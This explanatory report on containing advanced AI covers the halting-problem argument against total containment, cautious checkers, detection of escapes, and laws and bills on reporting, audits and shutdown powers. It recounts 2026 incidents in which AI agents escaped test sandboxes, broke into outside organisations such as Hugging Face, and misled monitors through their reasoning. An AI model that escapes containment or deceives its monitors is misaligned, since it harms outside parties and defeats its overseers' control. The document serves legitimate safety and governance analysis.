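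Anthropic's experience shows how an AI system's access can grow. In its account of how it contains its products, the company says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. That access is now routine. Anthropic believes that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of a failure, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing with the agent's access and abilities. As agents do more valuable work, companies also give up more by not using them.

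Each such decision may be sensible on its own. But the company can see the possible damage more easily than the chance of failure, which it has to estimate from models less capable than the next one.

Developers sometimes restrict access despite the pressure not to. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI removed its package server and Anthropic made sealed sandboxes its default for hacking tests. But both changes applied to tests, where outside access was mostly a convenience. Customers buy working agents to use with outside systems, so a developer that restricts this access may lose them to a competitor.

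### The halting-problem argument

Alfonseca and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because there is a limit on what any computer can calculate.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. In outline, suppose such a program existed, called Halt. A programmer could then write a program, Q, that reads the text of any program P and uses Halt to predict whether P would stop if given its own text. If Halt predicts that P would stop, Q runs forever. If Halt predicts that P would run forever, Q stops. When Q is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halt predicts, so a Halt that is always correct cannot exist.

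Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a program that checks for harm:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists, called Harm(R, D). For every program R and every input D, it finishes its work and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that harms people. T only calculates, so it harms nobody by itself.
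3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE exactly when T stops on input I.
5. This works for every T and I, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

For example, T might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. The checker would then have to settle the conjecture to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous. It cannot just run T and wait, because a search that has run for a year may still end tomorrow.

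To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and receive any input from the world. A checker for the machine would then have to work for every program, which is impossible.

This assumption also holds for an ordinary computer with enough memory, so the result does not depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without proof of safety, and that people are confident, for practical purposes, that their phones will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence is justified for a superintelligence, but that doubt does not come from the theorem.

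Strictly, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle follow a program on a fixed input until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so in practice this method is unusable for all but very small programs.

### Boundaries that refuse when in doubt

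The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide every case, not that every boundary must fail. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The impossibility result depends on both requirements. A boundary that blocks every action stops the harmful ones without having to predict which they are.

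Most of the limits that engineers use work without judging whether an action is harmful. An air gap blocks network traffic whether or not it is harmful. An allowlist only checks whether an address is on a list, which takes a fraction of a second and always produces a result.

A boundary can also block any program that it cannot prove safe. For example, a checker could search for a proof of safety for an hour and block the program if it finds none.

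| Program | Perfect checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Prints one line and stops | Allows it | Allows it |
| Adds two numbers, then does harm | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Searches for a counterexample that does not exist, and would do harm if it found one | Must allow it, since the harm never happens | Blocks it, if it finds no proof of safety within the hour |

A perfect checker is impossible, but a cautious one can limit its mistakes to blocking harmless programs. According to the published version of the argument, approximate methods would at best leave a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Those errors can also be limited to blocking harmless programs. A superintelligence could flood a cautious checker with programs that are hard to analyse, but this would only cause more refusals.

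*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), adds that engineers need to check particular programs, not all possible ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Engineers can also write software to be easier to verify, and might design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such restrictions would be too tight for a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER disagrees because even those problems do not require a machine to run every conceivable program, but it accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

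Some of the publicity overstated the theorem. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, as calling the containment algorithm "unusable". An algorithm that refuses when it reaches a time limit is usable, though it may refuse too much. The earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), concluded that containment was impossible. The 2021 version narrowed this to "total containment", which fits the proof better.

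A more basic problem for a practical checker is that nobody has written a complete rule for recognising harm, though software can recognise specific acts such as sending a message to a forbidden address. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that harm is a single, clearly labelled operation. A cautious checker can prove only that a program obeys the rules people have written. If those rules covered only files and network addresses, the checker would approve the formula for the drug that causes heart failure.

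### The case for containment first

In January 2026, LatestLY reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks safety and containment should come before the pursuit of full alignment. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he called both containment and alignment "red lines" that a company must satisfy before releasing a superintelligent system. He also promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its makers' control.

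There is a good argument for limiting a model's access before proving that it is aligned. Engineers can check a physical limit, such as whether a cable is connected, but nobody can yet verify a model's aims. A developer that waits for proof of alignment will run every earlier version without protection. It is also safest to study a model's aims inside a boundary.

Suleyman's reasons for thinking containment is possible are weaker. In *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, a 2023 Axios interview, he argued that people can keep control because AI depends on physical chips and cables, and because the internet is "quite a well-policed environment". He also cited aircraft, which became very safe under strict licensing. The hardware point holds as long as the system stays on machines its developer can switch off, but it is much less reassuring once the system has copied itself to other people's machines.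 The policing is patchy, since in 2026 two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Aviation regulators approve a fixed design, but a system that improves itself would change after approval.

Suleyman's Microsoft AI essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, argues that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence constantly, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how this could work. He mainly argues that containment is necessary, and offers much less evidence that it would succeed.

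The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more hopeful, arguing that people should treat AI as a normal technology whose specific risks they can identify and reduce. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they are "cautiously optimistic" that methods for controlling agents can keep pace with their abilities. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra spending on control is likely to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They want companies and governments to fund research, turn existing research into usable tools, and change how AI companies are run so that staff adopt those tools. Canada's national AI safety institute has begun similar work with containment guidance that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk, as the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers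 develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first admission supports the worry about competition, because known methods protect people only if companies use them.

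Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism rests partly on warnings arriving early. The agents of 2026 were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, so the public learned of the danger while the damage was small, which prompted real changes. But a system that is better at escaping may also be better at hiding. Their evidence also comes from agents whose methods a capable human team could have used, so it supports using ordinary engineering to contain systems of about that level. It is much weaker evidence about a system far more capable than the people who build its boundary.

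### Containment without detection

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in December 2026, Verma (2026) notes that developers quickly tightened their boundaries after the summer's incidents. But Verma argues that their ability to detect a loss of control, which both containment and control depend on, has not kept up with what AI can do.

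A boundary can hold when nobody is monitoring it, but its operators will not know whether it is holding, and in 2026 they were often wrong about this. Anthropic had no reason to look for the January intrusion while it believed that the test was sealed.

A tight boundary makes detection easier. A harmful message is hard to spot among thousands of ordinary ones if a sandbox may contact hundreds of websites. When no contact is allowed, a simple device can raise an alarm at any outgoing traffic without interpreting it. Detection that doesn't rely on interpretation matters more as systems become more capable, because a model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it, as Mythos 5's did. Verma's concern is therefore also a reason to prefer simple boundaries, which would let people detect an escape even by a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

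An oracle's bad advice would not set off such an alarm, because it leaves through the permitted channel. People would discover the harm only from its effects, perhaps years later.

### Time gained and false confidence

Even if no boundary is certain to hold a superintelligence, one might hold long enough to be useful. Developers could use that time to study the system, improve their alignment methods, or decide not to build a stronger one. How much time they gain depends on how quickly the system's abilities grow.

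Suppose that a boundary has a 1% chance of failing in its first year. If the chance stays at 1%, the boundary has about a 94% chance of lasting six years. If the chance doubles every year because the contained models keep improving, the probability of lasting six years is:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68 ≈ 0.49

Now suppose that engineers halve the boundary's initial chance of failure to 0.5%. It reaches the same odds after seven years. Under these assumptions, each halving gains only one year. The real rates are unknown, but the example shows why a developer cannot rely on a fixed boundary while its models keep improving. It has to keep strengthening the boundary or slow the growth in capability of the models it puts inside.

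A boundary can also make people less careful. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran hacking tests without monitors that they used elsewhere. Neither company has said that trust in the sandbox was the only reason, but both had too few other safeguards against a single mistake or flaw. With a superintelligence, false confidence in a boundary could be worse than having no boundary if it led a developer to build a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

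Whether a boundary reduces risk depends largely on what the developer does because of it. If the developer runs the same experiment it would have run anyway, the boundary can only help. If it uses the boundary to justify a more dangerous experiment, the boundary has to be good enough to offset the extra risk, and nobody knows how to measure that for a system more capable than its builders. A developer could guard against this temptation by deciding in advance which results would make it stop. For example, it could commit to halting the work if the system escapes an inner layer, instead of treating the escape as proof that the outer layer is good enough.

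## Who would set and inspect the limits: laws and proposals

A developer that sets its own conditions for stopping can later change them, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. A law could make such commitments binding, but as of December 2026, no law in California, New York or the European Union clearly requires a developer to keep a model in a sealed environment before releasing it. These laws mostly require developers to write and publish their own safety rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an international consensus on this approach. Illinois has also passed a law based on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

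### The laws already passed

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
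| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used to train them. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These include a model evading its developer's control, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every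 three months.

Under SB 53, the company therefore sets the limit. If its framework promises a sealed sandbox for dangerous tests, the company has to provide one, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. If the framework promises less, SB 53 does not require stronger containment. The law does not require an independent audit or provide for inspections of the test machines. The maximum fine for one violation amounts to no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

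New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required companies to report some failures of their controls even if nobody was hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor removed both provisions and brought the act close to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on inspection. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against security breaches and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to withdraw it from the market.

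A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, and in most cases they must bring in outside evaluators before release. They also agree to guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company, and the code lists sandboxes as one way to do this. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring containment. However, the provision is meant to keep the weights inside the company, and an agent can attack an outside company without moving its weights, as OpenAI's agents did.

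The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development, but it is unclear how far the legal duties apply to a model that a company only ever uses internally.

### Would a near miss have to be reported?

On 8 May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents tried to get online through the package server and failed. An outside authority that received a report of this near miss would have learned, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents in training were testing the boundary. None of the three laws requires such a report.

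Both state laws generally require a company to report an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the company must report even if no harm results. In California, this exception applies only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

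Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have to be reported in California. It injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the exception applied. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether exploiting a flaw in a server amounts to deceiving the company that runs it.

The European code fits the case better because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. But it is unclear whether the code covers this case, because an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. A near miss can require a signatory to update its risk report on a model, but the five-day deadline does not apply.

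All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so none would have shortened the months Anthropic took to discover its January intrusion.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the review of new models under a June 2026 White House order as voluntary. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

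*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who inspects | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Largely the developer, as there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
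| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Independent verification organisations | The developer may not release an unapproved model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The government, through safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Fines, a ban on release or an emergency order to stop; liability for harm to outsiders |

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a model "evading control" of its developer among the risks to manage. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have let the government suspend a model's development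 as well as its release, but would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

In August, one of the original sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, tried to add rules on containment itself. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he wanted them because of the attack on Hugging Face.

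Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval at release, which is a weakness for containment because the attacks of 2026 happened during tests, and a developer may test a model for months before it asks for approval. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups similarly asked the Senate in a letter for independent examination of models before companies deploy them internally.

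The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting this demand, since its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. But testing a model's hacking ability is dangerous even when a government evaluator does it. The evaluators would need a well-built sandbox of their own, as the UK AI Security Institute's experience showed.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule may do more for containment than the draft's tests. Hugging Face was a third party, so OpenAI would have had a financial reason to seal its sandbox even without inspections. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, limit how fast a company's models grow in capability. No other bill addresses the problem that a boundary built for one model may not contain the next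 one.

Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately. The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The other bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027. The House had been slow to act despite strong interest in AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

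### Shutdown powers

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of the House unveiled a "kill switch" bill. It would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

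Under a shutdown power, the government decides when a model has become too dangerous, and the shutdown is the penalty. It is hard to know when to use this power and on which model. During the attack on Hugging Face, neither company knew whose agents were responsible, so an official with a kill switch would not have known which model to shut down.

A shutdown power would be more useful against a developer that knows about a danger and refuses to act, or that wants to restart a test too soon. An outside authority could have ordered OpenAI to wait before restarting its tests in July, but only if someone had told the authority about the break-in on the package server. The power therefore depends on prompt reporting, and it works only while the model runs on machines whose owners can receive and obey an order.

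### What makes inspection work

Other industries have had outside security inspectors for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The oversight bodies behind these systems had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection.

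The study identifies four things such a system needs: a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile. When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps in security remain. The requirements should also be proportionate to a company's risk and resources, and companies should have a say in designing them.

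By this standard, California has an office to receive reports and penalties for violations, but the companies write most of the requirements and nobody checks compliance on site. The revised FRONTIER Act would require outside verification but set no binding federal standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its own framework even if that framework allowed a live package server in a hacking test. The text of SAFE includes all four elements, but CAISI would still have to find enough skilled staff.

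Mitch and colleagues also compared four ways to organise security for AI developers. They focused mainly on the theft and misuse of models, but inspectors would face much the same choice when guarding against escapes.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
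| Security conditions for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light, since firms choose their own practices |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they show how demanding strong inspection would be. The strictest version would include site visits, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower protection and attempts by government specialists to break in. A company that failed might have to suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues think the strict version may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter versions make sense if the danger is smaller.

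### Registration, deadlines and audits of test environments

A university asked Anna August, who audits AI systems, to check a chatbot that answered students' questions about the academic calendar. She found that it had begun opening students' personal records, which it did not need. It did nothing further with them, and the engineers fixed the fault. Nobody officially recorded the incident, because no rule required it. August (2026) reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that most organisations she audits keep no official records of such incidents, so outsiders learn of a failure only if the people who built the system choose to tell them.

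She proposes that the law require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and let independent auditors examine their test environments as well as their released products. She presents this as an alternative to a pause in AI development, which she thinks is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first.

Registration would have helped least in 2026. It would give regulators a list of models to watch, but the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had not been deployed, so a rule requiring registration before deployment might not have covered it.

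A fixed reporting deadline would be more useful. If a 15-day deadline had run from Irregular's notice to developers in late July, Google would have had to report its three cases by mid-August, about a month before it confirmed them. The university case in August also shows why the duty to report should cover near misses. The EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems begins only in December 2027 and, as she points out, will not cover near misses.

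There could be too many reports to read. August notes that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens sent in only about 100 reports a year, few enough for a small staff to read. If a rule covered every blocked connection, the important reports would be hard to find. Legislators could instead require a report whenever a model gets past at least one enforced layer, even if the next layer stops it. This rule would have covered OpenAI's agents when they first reached the internet in May.

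Audits of test environments are the most valuable of her three proposals, because that is where the failures occurred. An auditor who tried to open an outside website from one of Irregular's test machines would have discovered within minutes that the machine was online. The auditor would probably have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server, but could have asked why a hacking test needed a server with a live connection.

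### Objections to outside rules

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the evaluation would mean little unless CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Anthropic proposed a stronger version the same month, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Khan, writing about OpenAI's framework, doubts that the government has the expertise to evaluate frontier models. For example, there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control, so a law cannot enforce a limit on it.

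The shortage of expertise matters less for inspecting containment than for judging models. An inspector can check whether a test machine can reach the internet, or whether an agent can change its own permissions, without a theory of loss of control. Many network engineers already have these skills. Khan also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

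Another objection is that fixed rules will soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

He is right about detailed technical rules. A law that required a particular kind of container in 2024 might protect nobody now. But some requirements go out of date slowly. Anderson's three conditions for a trustworthy check date from 1972, and many products still fail them. A private market also has a weakness, since developers may all choose the same supplier, as four of them did with Irregular. Khan warns that a regulator that updates its standards often to avoid rigidity also gives the companies with the most technical knowledge repeated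 chances to influence those standards.

The terms of even a sensible rule can be hard to define. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. She also worries that if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal system was ready, neither would apply for a time. The three current bills avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

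The last common objection is that audits would burden small companies, which cannot spread the cost over billions in revenue. Most of the laws and bills address this with thresholds. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and an earlier draft of what became the FRONTIER Act applied only above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Khan replies that an audit could still act as a tollbooth for a start-up about to cross the threshold, so much of the burden depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audit.

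But a revenue threshold doesn't reliably reflect how dangerous a company's tests are. A small company that runs a capable model without safeguards on an internet-connected machine can harm outsiders as easily as a large one can. It might be fairer to exempt small firms from long reports and annual audits, but not from the basic duty to isolate dangerous tests.

### When anyone can download the weights

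All of these rules depend on somebody controlling the machines on which the model runs. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer's sandbox, network gateway and monitors. The new user decides whether to build a boundary, and can often retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Once people have downloaded a model's files, no single party controls the limits on its use. The European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, and the developer could take down the files, but copies on other people's computers would keep working. An American shutdown order would not stop those copies either. Governments could still regulate companies that use the model and cloud providers that rent out computers. That would cover much ordinary business use, but not people who run the model privately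 or in another country.

Signatories to the EU's code do not have to apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because securing it would achieve little when anyone can download a better one. Each release of a more capable open model therefore reduces the range of models the code protects.

A law can have the most effect just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication is permanent. With a hosted model, the developer can partly undo a mistake by restricting or withdrawing the model. This difference is a good argument for an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's, at least for the most capable open models. The drawback is that such a rule could also hinder defenders, who use open models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack.

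### Is there a uranium for AI?

Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have suggested an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear controls extend across borders because a bomb or a reactor needs plutonium or enriched uranium. These materials are scarce, so governments can restrict who gets them, and the IAEA can check what happens to them.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this would not work, because AI has no such material. Export controls work only if the countries imposing them control something others cannot get elsewhere. Models are software, and people can copy software and technical knowledge without limit. Developers also have commercial reasons to distribute their models widely.

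The usual reply is that advanced chips partly fill the role of uranium. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A government that knows where the chips are can make a fair guess at who could train the next frontier model, and can inspect those companies first.

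AI Frontiers considers chips the closest equivalent, but a poor one. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that he said he had not known about it. Chinese manufacturers may also catch up eventually, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer or older chips. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls can slow the spread of the technology but cannot stop it, and favors international standards bodies like the one for civil aviation.

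For containment, the reply holds better for large-scale uses of AI than for running a single model. Training a frontier model or running thousands of agents at once takes a great deal of hardware, which is hard to hide. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so a shortage of chips would make an attack on that scale harder for most people to repeat. Running one copy of a downloaded model takes far less hardware, and the chips for it are already in offices and data centres around the world. Chip controls can help a regulator find and supervise the few companies that build the most capable models, but give it very little control over models that those companies or their foreign competitors have already published.
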